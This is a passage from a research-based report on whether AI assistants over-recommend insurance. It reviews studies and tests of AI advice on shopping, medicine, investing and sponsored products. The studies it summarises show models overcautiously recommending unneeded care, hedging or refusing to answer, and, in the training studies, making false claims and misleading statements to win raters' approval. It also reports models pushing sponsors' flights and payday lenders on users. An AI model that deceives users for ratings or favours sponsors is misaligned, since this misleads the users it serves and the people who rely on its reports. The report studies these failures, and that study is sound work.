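An assistant could recommend too much cover, even without a sales script or bonus scheme, if its training had rewarded such answers. In preference training, raters choose between pairs of answers, and their choices guide the model. The effect depends on what the raters like and how much they know when they choose.

### Why ratings might favour cover

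Suppose an assistant has to tell each user either to buy a policy or not to. If q is the chance that this user will need the cover, "buy" is the better advice on average when

q > waste / (waste + missed)

Here "waste" is what a user loses by buying cover they turn out not to need, and "missed" is what they lose by going without cover they do need. A £100 policy against a £500 bill wastes £100 if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, a user without the policy is £400 worse off than one who bought it. The threshold is therefore £100/£500, or 20%. (The formula ignores the extra that a cautious person would pay for certainty, which is small for losses of this size.)

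Now suppose that raters treat missed cover as five times worse than the financial loss justifies, so they judge answers as if the loss were £2,000. The threshold then falls to £100/£2,100, or about 4.8%. A user with a 10% chance of needing the policy would do better without it, because buying wastes £90 on average and going without costs only £40. But these raters would prefer an answer recommending the policy, and a model trained on their choices would learn to recommend it. It would make the same mistake with everyone whose chance of needing the cover was between 4.8% and 20%.

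The numbers are illustrative, and the fivefold weight is invented. The argument assumes that raters cannot tell whether the advice was right, that they mind missed cover more than wasted money, and that training passes that preference on to the model. The experiments below support the first and third assumptions. None tested the second, which would mean asking raters to choose between two similar answers, one recommending the insurance and the other rejecting it.

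Raters may lean towards cover, because many buyers of add-on insurance say they want to avoid regret, and an uninsured loss is much easier to notice than a wasted premium. But raters might also like advice that exposes a rip-off. If they gave wasted money five times its proper weight, the threshold for recommending cover would rise to about 56%, and a user with a 40% chance of needing the policy would wrongly go without.

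The argument is also weaker for very poor products. For the £80 warranty against a £150 repair, the threshold is 53% and the chance of a repair is 10%, so raters would prefer "buy" only if they weighed missed cover more than ten times too heavily. If raters lean moderately towards caution, assistants trained on their ratings are more likely to recommend mediocre policies than terrible ones.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

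*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when raters judge shopping advice before they know how the purchase turned out. In the main task, a user wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the descriptions of three products, but the user sees at most their prices. After talking to the chatbot, the user buys one of the products or nothing. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a product with the feature scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest product that has it.

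The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model played the users and raters. In one version, the raters judged each conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, they first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Raters who have to guess the outcome rely partly on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can get better ratings by raising false hopes, which doesn't work when raters see the outcome first.

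With immediate ratings, one version of Llama-2-7B earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its users' average score for their purchases was −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated users must have made one. When raters saw outcomes first, the average rating fell to 0.41, but users' average score rose to +0.18. The researchers found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

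They then recruited 200 people to try two versions of Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the best evidence that raters cannot recognise bad shopping advice when they first read it. It is also relevant to over-recommendation, because participants could choose not to buy anything. However, those who didn't buy learned nothing more, so they could not regret missing a suitable product.

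In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers examined models from that work more closely. They asked about a feature of the cheapest product in 3,600 scenarios and varied what the assistant knew about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

| What the description showed | Before preference training | After preference training |
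|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training did not seem to make the models much more confused about the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated what the models "believed" from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that the models' claims had diverged from those estimates. The models also paltered more, misleading people with statements that are literally true. An assistant that praises a warranty's peace of mind but leaves out the failure rate is doing much the same thing. Paltering lowered users' scores by 0.89 after training, compared with 0.49 before.

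These two papers are not independent evidence, because they share trained models. The models were small even by the standards of the time, and a language model did most of the rating. Large developers train on a far wider range of tasks, so the effect may be a different size in current assistants.

In these experiments, the chatbot's mistake was telling a user who wanted a television that a particular one would do, rather than being too cautious. The nearest equivalent in PPI is the seller who assured a self-employed borrower that the policy would cover them. Someone who asks whether they need insurance at all might be pleased by either answer, so the results do not show whether immediate ratings would push the advice towards buying or against it.

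Showing raters the outcome may not work as well for insurance, because whether somebody claims on a policy is partly luck, unlike whether a television has 8K resolution. Suppose that 30% of users will need the £100 policy, which is above the 20% threshold, so "buy" is the right advice. If raters judge each case only by how it turned out, "don't buy" will win 70% of the comparisons. A comparison records which answer won but not how much money was at stake, so the model would learn to advise against the policy. In effect, it would recommend any kind of cover only when the user had more than a 50% chance of needing it, which would be dangerous for a household with a 2% chance of losing its home.

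Raters could avoid this error by looking at what happened to a hundred similar users instead of one, and adding up the money they gained and lost. They would also have to count an unused policy as a cost. Real customers often don't seem to, since many buyers in the FCA's survey were satisfied with policies they had not yet used.

### Training on sales results

An operator that wanted more sales could train its assistant on what sells instead of on ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing pitches for electronics, based on real Amazon product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which pitch they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked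 new pitches for misrepresentation.

| | Pitches with misrepresentation | Share of contests won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 2.28% | – |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 2.41% | 56.3% |
| Llama, trained on comments too | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 1.43% | 50.1% |
| Qwen, trained on comments too | 1.27% | 50.5% |

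The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% is a relative increase, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3% raised Llama's misrepresentation by under 6%.

Training increased misrepresentation in all four cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more than Llama's, yet its sales hardly changed, so false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded customers. In a separate test with real people, 56.2% of choices went to pitches from the Llama model trained on comments, and GPT-4o found no misrepresentation in more than 97% of that model's pitches.

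This makes the experiment's results on lying less alarming than the headline figures suggest, but it doesn't reduce the concern about mis-selling, because an accurate pitch can still sell something to a person who doesn't need it. El and Zou could not measure this, because their customers chose between two pitches for the same product and could not refuse both. An experiment on insurance would need to let customers refuse, and to include some who should.

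Operators can also steer an assistant without training it, for example by instructing it to favour a sponsor. Such an instruction leaves a written record, whereas training on sales may leave only a dataset of conversations that ended in a sale, none of them obviously improper.

### Caution in medical advice

Researchers have measured over-recommendation most thoroughly in medicine, where an assistant may suggest a scan or a hospital admission that the patient doesn't need. An early study, *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo real notes from emergency department visits and compared their recommendations with what the hospital had done. In a representative sample of 1,000 visits, the hospital admitted 238 patients.

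| | Recommended for admission | Of these, not admitted by the hospital | Admitted patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | 230 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-4-turbo, asked plainly | 805 | 568 | 1 |
| GPT-4-turbo, told to suggest admission only "if absolutely required" | 680 | 447 | 5 |

GPT-4-turbo behaved as if its threshold for admission were very low, and explicitly telling it to hold back only partly changed this. The low threshold may still have been right. Compared with the doctor, the model recommended 489 more unneeded admissions and missed 86 fewer patients, or roughly six extra admissions for each additional patient caught. If missing a patient is more than six times as bad as admitting one unnecessarily, the model's advice was better than the doctor's, leaving aside whether the hospital had enough beds. Few people would accept the same trade for a kettle warranty, and these tests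 don't show whether a model would raise its threshold when less is at stake.

The results for antibiotics suggest that it might. GPT-3.5-turbo recommended them for 804 of the 1,000 patients, though only 172 had received them. GPT-4-turbo recommended them for 223, fewer than the doctor's 238. Medical writing is full of warnings against unnecessary antibiotics, and perhaps the newer model had learned more from them. Consumer journalism is full of warnings about extended warranties, so a model might give cautious advice about health in general and sceptical advice about warranties.

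Later tests have found over-caution again, though less consistently. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with practising physicians on decisions about home care, clinic visits and tests. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The gap often widened when the researchers changed the patient's gender or made the description more emotional or anxious. An anxious borrower might likewise get more cautious advice than a calm one with the same finances. But the models varied, and Qwen2.5-32B discouraged home care less often than several others and did more harm by withholding care that patients needed.

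The same system can be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. The tool recommended more urgent care than necessary in 64.8% of its responses to non-urgent cases, usually a routine appointment. It recommended less urgent care than necessary in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, although these emergencies involved only two medical conditions, and it missed none of four textbook emergencies in a further test. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the tool may tend to give middling answers.

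In the non-urgent cases, the tool over-reacted 95.3% of the time when the description contained only symptoms and history, but 34.4% of the time when it also included test results and examination findings. If the same holds for insurance, an assistant that asks about sick pay and savings should recommend less unneeded cover than one that answers straight away.

Other recent studies have found models recommending too much care or too little. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports that one model kept proposing further examinations for cancer patients and never recommended palliative care. By contrast, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports a model failing to treat urgent symptoms as urgent. A November 2026 study of respiratory advice, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large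 language models*, found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models, but that all three sometimes understated how urgently patients needed care.

Outside medicine, *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tested GPT-4o as an adviser that decides which university students need staff to intervene. Under the reference policy, 70.1% of students needed no action at one point in the term, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73.5% of all students. Models trained on examples of the policy came much closer to the policy's rate. The paper promotes such a system as an alternative to chatbots, so a poor result for GPT-4o helps its case. The finding is still relevant to insurance because unnecessary contact with staff is a minor waste, closer to an unneeded warranty than to an unneeded hospital stay.

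None of these studies compared a model before and after preference training, so they cannot identify the cause of the models' caution. Gourabathina and colleagues mention training for helpfulness and harmlessness as one possible explanation. The models may equally have learned caution from medical websites, which have long told readers to see a doctor if in doubt.

### Alignment training and attitudes to risk

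Alignment training is intended to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports that aligned models made more risk-averse investment decisions, and that telling a model to adopt a different attitude to risk did not easily override this. The paper suggests that the risk aversion might come from a general emphasis on safety and caution.

Ordinary risk aversion barely changes what the £80 warranty is worth, so even a risk-averse assistant would advise against it if it did the sums. Risk aversion might lead an assistant to recommend insurance against losing an income, but many households do need that cover. An assistant's preference for cautious portfolios could therefore have a different cause from a habit of recommending unneeded travel insurance.

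However, an assistant may answer as a typical person would instead of doing the calculation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments originally designed for people. On tasks that measure preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. People overpay heavily to insure small losses, so an assistant that resembled them in this would recommend cover too often, and progress in AI would not necessarily correct that.

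### Biases against recommending cover

Preference training can also make models reluctant to recommend action. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit.

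The researchers then compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned for use as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that tuning had neither. The medical studies lack this sort of comparison. The result suggests that training for chatbot use can make a model less inclined to recommend action. A borrower who asked such an assistant "should I buy this insurance?" would be more likely to hear "no".

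The size of this bias varies widely between models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of moral dilemmas, with doing nothing leading to opposite outcomes in the two versions of each pair. A model that chose to do nothing in both versions was favouring inaction itself rather than a particular outcome. Models did this in between 6% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Gemma 3 12B), and within each model family the larger model had the lower rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often showed the opposite bias, choosing to act in both versions of 23% of the pairs. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and the rates were lower on the dilemmas they left out. Buying a warranty rarely poses a moral dilemma, so the bias might be weaker still there.

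A bias towards inaction could also lead customers to buy insurance, because doing nothing means buying the policy if it is already in the basket. An assistant with this bias might advise one customer not to add a policy and another, with identical needs, to leave it in. The bias would therefore benefit retailers that pre-tick the box, even though it would reduce other retailers' sales.

Another possibility is that the assistant agrees with whatever the user seems to think, as the Indian insurance agents often did. It would then tell a user who called PPI a rip-off that they were right, even if they had no savings and an insecure job. In the ChatGPT Health test, the researchers sometimes added a remark that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Where two levels of urgency were both reasonable, the remark raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. But of the 40 answers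 that changed, with or without the remark, only 21 moved towards less urgent care, so this is weak evidence that the tool simply agrees with the family or friends.

Finally, an assistant may avoid giving any recommendation. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two models, 1,000 times each, for advice on whether to divert a runaway trolley to save lives. GPT-4o gave no clear answer 26.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for o1-mini, a model designed to reason before it answers. But when the dilemma involved pushing a man to his death, o1-mini refused to answer a third of the requests.

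Tests that force a model to choose between fixed options can hide this behaviour, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge of their own. An insurance assistant might reply that cover "can be worthwhile, depending on your circumstances". This would not count as over-recommendation, but it would leave a customer at the till with only the seller's pitch to go on. Preference training may encourage such replies, since Liang and colleagues found that it increased vague qualifiers as well as false claims.

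### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations predict different insurance advice for the same person. Take the user with a 10% chance of needing the £100 policy, who should not buy it, and change only how the question comes up:

| What drives the advice | Policy not yet in the basket | Policy already in the basket | User says they distrust insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate weighing of costs | Don't buy | Remove it | Don't buy |
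| Raters' fear of missed cover | Buy | Keep it | Buy |
| Bias towards inaction | Don't buy | Keep it | Don't buy |
| Agreement with the user | Depends on the user's tone | Depends on the user's tone | Don't buy |
| Hedging | No clear advice | No clear advice | No clear advice |

Researchers should pair the last column with one in which the user has a 40% chance of needing the policy, so that "don't buy" is bad advice and agreeing with a sceptic is an error. They should also ask "should I leave it in?" to distinguish a bias towards "no" from a bias towards inaction, because answering "no" would then mean removing the policy.

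Researchers could vary the user's chance of needing the policy in small steps to find the threshold where the advice switches from "don't buy" to "buy". A switch near 20% would mean the assistant weighs the costs about right, and one near 5% would fit the argument about cautious raters. Repeating the test with different prices would show whether the threshold moves as it should. A model that had learned only that warranties are bad value might correctly advise against buying at 10% but wrongly give the same advice at 40%.

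Researchers could still confuse caution with a general readiness to approve purchases, which immediate ratings produced in the shopping experiments. To tell them apart, they could ask about an extra that offers no protection, such as an expensive cable for a new television. A cautious assistant has no reason to recommend the cable, while an assistant trained to please shoppers or make sales might recommend both the cable and the policy.

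To find out whether training is responsible, researchers would need to run these tests on the same model before and after preference training. They could also test whether raters favour over-recommendation by showing them pairs of answers that match in length, tone and accuracy and differ only in whether they recommend the policy. If the raters know the user's chance of needing it, their choices will show how heavily they weigh missed cover against wasted money. If they weigh the two about equally, the argument that ratings favour over-recommendation would fail. This test would cost far less than training a model.

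## Tests of assistants with no stake in the sale

Nobody seems to have published paired tests of this kind on insurance. But researchers and consumer groups have put many other money questions to assistants whose developers gained nothing from any particular answer. Their results show what assistants actually advise, whereas the training experiments mostly showed what assistants could learn to advise. The results are relevant to the fourth condition, that the adviser overstates the need for a product or does not check the buyer's eligibility.

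### Two tests by Which?

In September 2025 Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not normally need. Which? reported this error only from ChatGPT.

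The FSA often found that sellers had implied PPI was compulsory, so ChatGPT's answer looks like a classic mis-sale. But a traveller who believed it might still have bought a worthwhile policy, because medical treatment abroad can be very expensive and travel insurance was the best value of the add-ons for which the FCA had claims ratios.

A second test, in 2026, produced an error that could do more harm. Which? asked five free tools 15 personal finance questions, including one about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, and deliberately did not say that the user was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over 60 to 180 days of medical history. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. Someone who had heart treatment a year ago could follow that answer, not declare the treatment, and pay for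 a policy that refuses their claim, much as many PPI customers did.

| Tool | Score in 2025 (40 mixed questions) | Score in 2026 (15 money questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

In the first test, experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (giving clear warnings where needed). The second test used similar criteria and added honesty. An overall score doesn't show whether a tool recommends too much insurance or too little. Perplexity came first in the first test and joint last in the second, perhaps only because the second set of questions suited it less.

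The mistakes did not consistently favour sellers. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that all six tools suggested passengers could get compensation for a disrupted flight only if the airline was at fault, which is too generous to airlines. ChatGPT and Perplexity also favoured sellers when they gave the links to paid tax-refund services mentioned earlier. But Google AI Overviews and Meta AI wrongly told customers that they could leave any slow broadband contract without a penalty, and Copilot promised a full refund for every cancelled or delayed flight. Errors in both directions look more like general inaccuracy than a bias towards sellers, although there are too few to be sure.

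Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. Josh Wilson, who ran the second test, accepted in an interview with Rowe (*Can AI replace financial advice?*) that it was a snapshot. He argued that the scope for harm would be enormous even if only one user in ten or twenty got such bad answers.

Wilson is right that one bad answer proves such answers are possible, but it is a very poor guide to how common they are. One error in one attempt is statistically compatible with any error rate from about 3% to 100%. Good answers are no more conclusive. If a tool gives a certain wrong answer to 5% of users, a single attempt has a 5% chance of catching it. To be reasonably confident that a tool makes a given mistake less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row, because a tool with a 1% error rate would still give 300 correct answers in a row about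 one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

The second test also checked whether the tools asked about the user's circumstances. When asked how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about salary and deposit, while the two Google tools initially asked only about salary. This is encouraging, but the tools may not ask anything before answering "do I need this insurance?", because they don't need the user's details to produce an answer, as they do for a mortgage estimate.

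### Caution in investment advice

Most of the nine language models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). The researchers asked the models and 190 advisers to choose one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

On the researchers' assumptions, £100,000 invested as the advisers recommended would grow by about 4.3% a year, to about £230,700 after 20 years. The most cautious model's choices would grow by about 3.2% a year, to £189,100, which is 18% less. The safer portfolios were hardly any less volatile over the long term. However, human advisers typically charge 1% a year, which would cut the client's total to £190,300. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would be better off with even the most cautious model.

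The advisers are also an imperfect standard. They tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, particularly when recommending riskier portfolios. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes them as private bankers in Western Europe who answered in late 2019 and early 2020. The models had to reply with only a portfolio number, so they could not ask questions or explain their choice.

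That earlier version tested only GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. Given only the client's details, GPT-4o chose portfolios 0.19 steps safer than the advisers' on the seven-step scale, and Gemini's were 1.15 steps safer. Baeckström and Matkovskyy concluded that language models were systematically more conservative than advisers. By July 2026 they had tested more models, and some of the newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers did. One configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern. A bias found in one generation of models may therefore be absent or reversed in the next.

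Most of the models also responded less to differences between clients than the advisers did. For insurance, this may matter more than how cautious the models were on average, because the value of a policy like PPI depends heavily on the borrower's circumstances.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used questions closer to those people really ask. They asked 952 American adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing in their own words. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89, with realistic wages, job losses and market returns. A second model turned each written answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.

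GPT-5.2's advice would have improved most people's finances by the standards of textbook theory. Over 99% of the simulated people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, whereas a third of the survey respondents held none. Employed people following the advice held 71% of their savings in shares on average. That is well above the roughly 40% held by respondents who owned any shares, but below the 86% prescribed under the researchers' theoretical model.

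The assistant's advice leaned heavily towards saving. About 83% of its answers mentioned an emergency fund or other ready cash, although only 6% of users had raised the subject. Choukhmane and colleagues could match the amount it recommended saving only by assuming that users valued next year's spending slightly more than this year's, which few people do.

### Why cautious investing is weak evidence about insurance

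Ordinary risk aversion barely affects what a small warranty is worth, so a model that recommends safe portfolios would not necessarily recommend such a warranty. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2's advice fitted a relative risk aversion of about 5.2. Using that figure instead of the 3 in the earlier examples raises the value of the £80 warranty by only 11p, to £15.26.

For the household that risked losing £80,000 of its £100,000, the same change raises the most it should pay for full cover from about £17,800 to about £50,000. So a consistently cautious assistant should recommend protection against disaster much more strongly, but warranties hardly more than before.

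Savings are also the main alternative to payment protection. An assistant that persuades people to save several months' expenses reduces their need for PPI, so this form of caution could lead to fewer insurance sales.

When the simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice led them to cut their spending by about half as well, even though they had plenty of savings. An assistant that overlooks savings after a job loss might also overlook them when deciding whether a borrower needs PPI. Spending fell less with a structured prompt that set out the person's finances in full and asked for professional advice based on financial theory.

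### Favourite products without a sponsor

Assistants can favour particular products even when nobody has paid for the preference. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models, all now out of date, to recommend shares, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products in thousands of invented situations. The models repeatedly chose the same few products, including shares in Apple and Microsoft. Telling them to avoid bias did not remove the pattern.

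The researchers measured the concentration with a Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally often and close to 1 when a few products get nearly all the recommendations. The average was about 0.93. This may overstate the concentration, because the index counts only products that a model mentioned at least once, so a few stray mentions can raise it sharply. If a model recommends ten funds 100 times each, its index is 0. If it also mentions 90 other funds once each, the index rises to 0.82, although its recommendations have become slightly more varied.

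Concentrated recommendations are not necessarily bad advice, either. If one index fund is the cheapest, a good adviser should keep recommending it. Zhi and colleagues also told the models to output only product names and amounts, so the models could not recommend buying nothing. The study is good evidence that models favour certain products, but it cannot show whether they recommend buying too often.

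GPT-5.2 also named products unprompted. Fewer than 3% of the users in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey named a specific fund or other investment product, but Vanguard products appeared in 6% of the answers and iShares products in 2.9%. Vanguard is known for low fees, so customers probably lost little. But an assistant that habitually named one insurance company would give it, without payment, some of the protection from competition that lenders had at the point of sale.

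An assistant's wording may also affect how much weight people give its recommendations. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 shopping questions from real users three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of these answers, but only after recommending a product.

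The FSA would have objected if a seller who claimed to be giving only information had said "my pick". But these users had asked which phone or laptop to buy, so they wanted an opinion. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the tool, asking again also changed whether the answer called any product the best.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent the same questions through the interfaces that software developers use. On average, the developer and consumer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their source websites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. Researchers often use developer access, as Baeckström and Matkovskyy did, because it lets them ask thousands of questions cheaply, but their results may not match what a customer sees on a phone. It is also becoming less safe to assume that an assistant's developer has no stake in the sale, since OpenAI extended advertising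 in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026.

### The missing test of insurance advice

No published test appears to measure how often general-purpose assistants recommend warranties, credit insurance, income protection or life cover to people who do not need them. Choukhmane and colleagues included insurance among the 27 topics they looked for in GPT-5.2's answers, but they counted any mention of it, so reminding somebody to budget for their existing car insurance would count the same as telling them to buy life cover.

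Developers of insurance software have tested related abilities. *INSEva* (2025), a Chinese benchmark of insurance knowledge, includes a case about a family with a mortgage. The correct answer is life, critical illness and medical cover, which the model DeepSeek-R1 gave. That may well be good advice for the family, but a test with only such cases would give full marks to an assistant that recommended cover to everyone. To detect this fault, the test would also need cases about people who should buy nothing.

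*InsurAgent* (2025) tested whether models could predict who buys flood insurance. When playing householders, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 overestimated how likely those householders were to buy it, with average errors of 50 and 42 percentage points respectively. An assistant that thinks nearly everyone buys cover might present it as the normal choice. But the models may have been describing what a prudent householder ought to do, in which case their errors wouldn't necessarily lead to bad advice.

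Judging recommendations is difficult even when the product is simpler than insurance. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) checked 3,129 car recommendations against users' stated requirements, such as four-wheel drive or a manual gearbox. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 did not, but could not settle the other 2,739, mostly because the answer did not identify the exact version of the car. They found no violations by GPT-5 or Claude Opus, but there may be some among the unsettled cases.

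In one of the mistakes Hallak and colleagues list, a user mentions harsh winters and the assistant treats four-wheel drive as a requirement instead of asking about it. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with insurance. If a user mentioned worrying about the boiler, it might conclude that they need boiler cover without asking about the boiler's age or their savings.

### When recommending more cover is right

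The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance reports that 30% of UK consumers hold life insurance or income protection, which replaces part of a person's earnings if they cannot work. Many of the others probably should, so it could be good if assistants led more people to buy these policies.

The 30% figure does not measure how many people lack cover they need. A single person with no dependants may not need life insurance, and somebody with generous sick pay may not need income protection. If, for illustration, half of all adults needed one of these policies, at least 20 out of every 100 adults would need cover and lack it, and as many as 50 would if none of the existing policyholders needed theirs. An assistant that told all 70 uninsured adults to buy would be right about 20 to 50 of them and wrong about the rest.

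Going without needed insurance can cost a household much more than buying a poor warranty. With the original risk aversion of 3, full cover at £3,000 would be worth about £14,800 more than its price to the household facing the £80,000 loss. A shopper who buys the £80 warranty wastes about £65. On those figures, an assistant that talks one such household out of its policy does as much harm as one that sells about 230 unneeded warranties. PPI's reputation could make this mistake more likely if models have learned from years of news coverage that insurance sold with loans is a swindle.

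The best answer may also be a different product. A borrower with two children, no sick pay and little savings might ask whether to take the lender's expensive payment protection. An answer of "no" would be correct but incomplete, yet it would pass a test for over-recommendation. If the assistant never mentions income protection or life insurance from another provider, it leaves the family exposed to the risk the borrower asked about.

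## Experiments on assistants whose operator profits from the sale

If the lender runs the assistant, that borrower is asking advice from a firm that earns money when the answer is yes. Operators of general-purpose chatbots have also begun to earn money from purchases, although so far mostly by showing advertisements near the chatbots' answers.

### How assistants earn money from purchases

An operator can sell labelled advertisements, take a referral fee when a user follows a link and buys something, charge merchants commission at a checkout inside the chatbot, or use the assistant as its own salesperson. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what the main companies officially said about their services as of May 2026:

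| Service | Advertising and shopping |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI says they do not influence answers. It is also building a checkout. |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI-written summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping. Conversations may affect which ads users see elsewhere on Meta's services. |
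| Perplexity | Purchases inside the service for US users. Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. |
| Claude | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements, according to Anthropic |

The comparison does not mention insurance, so it doesn't show whether insurers already advertise this way. They could easily do so, because the standard categories that advertisers use to match ads to content include insurance (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*). OpenAI selects ads mainly by their relevance to the conversation, so an ad for payment protection could appear just as somebody asks about a loan. That would meet the second and third of the five conditions (an offer during another decision, and a seller who profits). An impartial answer above the ad would not meet the fourth condition, that the adviser overstates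 the need.

Referral fees are harder to see. Assistants often look things up with outside tools, which return text for the model to use in its answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) checked 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and found evidence of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads it collected carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. Most of the ads it could trace to the tool's operator were unlabelled referral links.

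An assistant whose developer earns nothing could therefore pass on a recommendation that earns somebody else a fee, without the user or the developer knowing. Susan Plevin's broker and lender also took commission without her knowledge, but they were parties to the sale. Tools that supply such recommendations are rare for now, though the count excluded servers that require a login.

### Flights, study tools and payday loans

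*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in situations where the user's interests conflicted with the operator's. In the main test, the model served as the assistant on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The site's standing instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. The researchers chose the airlines that paid commission at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the average results.

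They then varied what the user wanted. The table shows the four tests and the PPI conditions that each most resembles.

| What the user asked for | What the models did | Closest PPI condition |
|---|---|---|
| A flight recommendation, with a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the other | 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time | Poor value |
| To book a particular flight that was not sponsored | Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored one. GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. | An offer during another decision |
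| Help with a maths problem, when study services were sponsors | Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a service in 47% of answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% | An unneeded product |
| Advice on serious money trouble, when payday lenders were sponsors | Nine of ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time | A harmful product and a failure to check suitability |

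Every test included the third condition, that someone profits. None tested the fifth, because the conversations ended before a user could have discovered a mistake.

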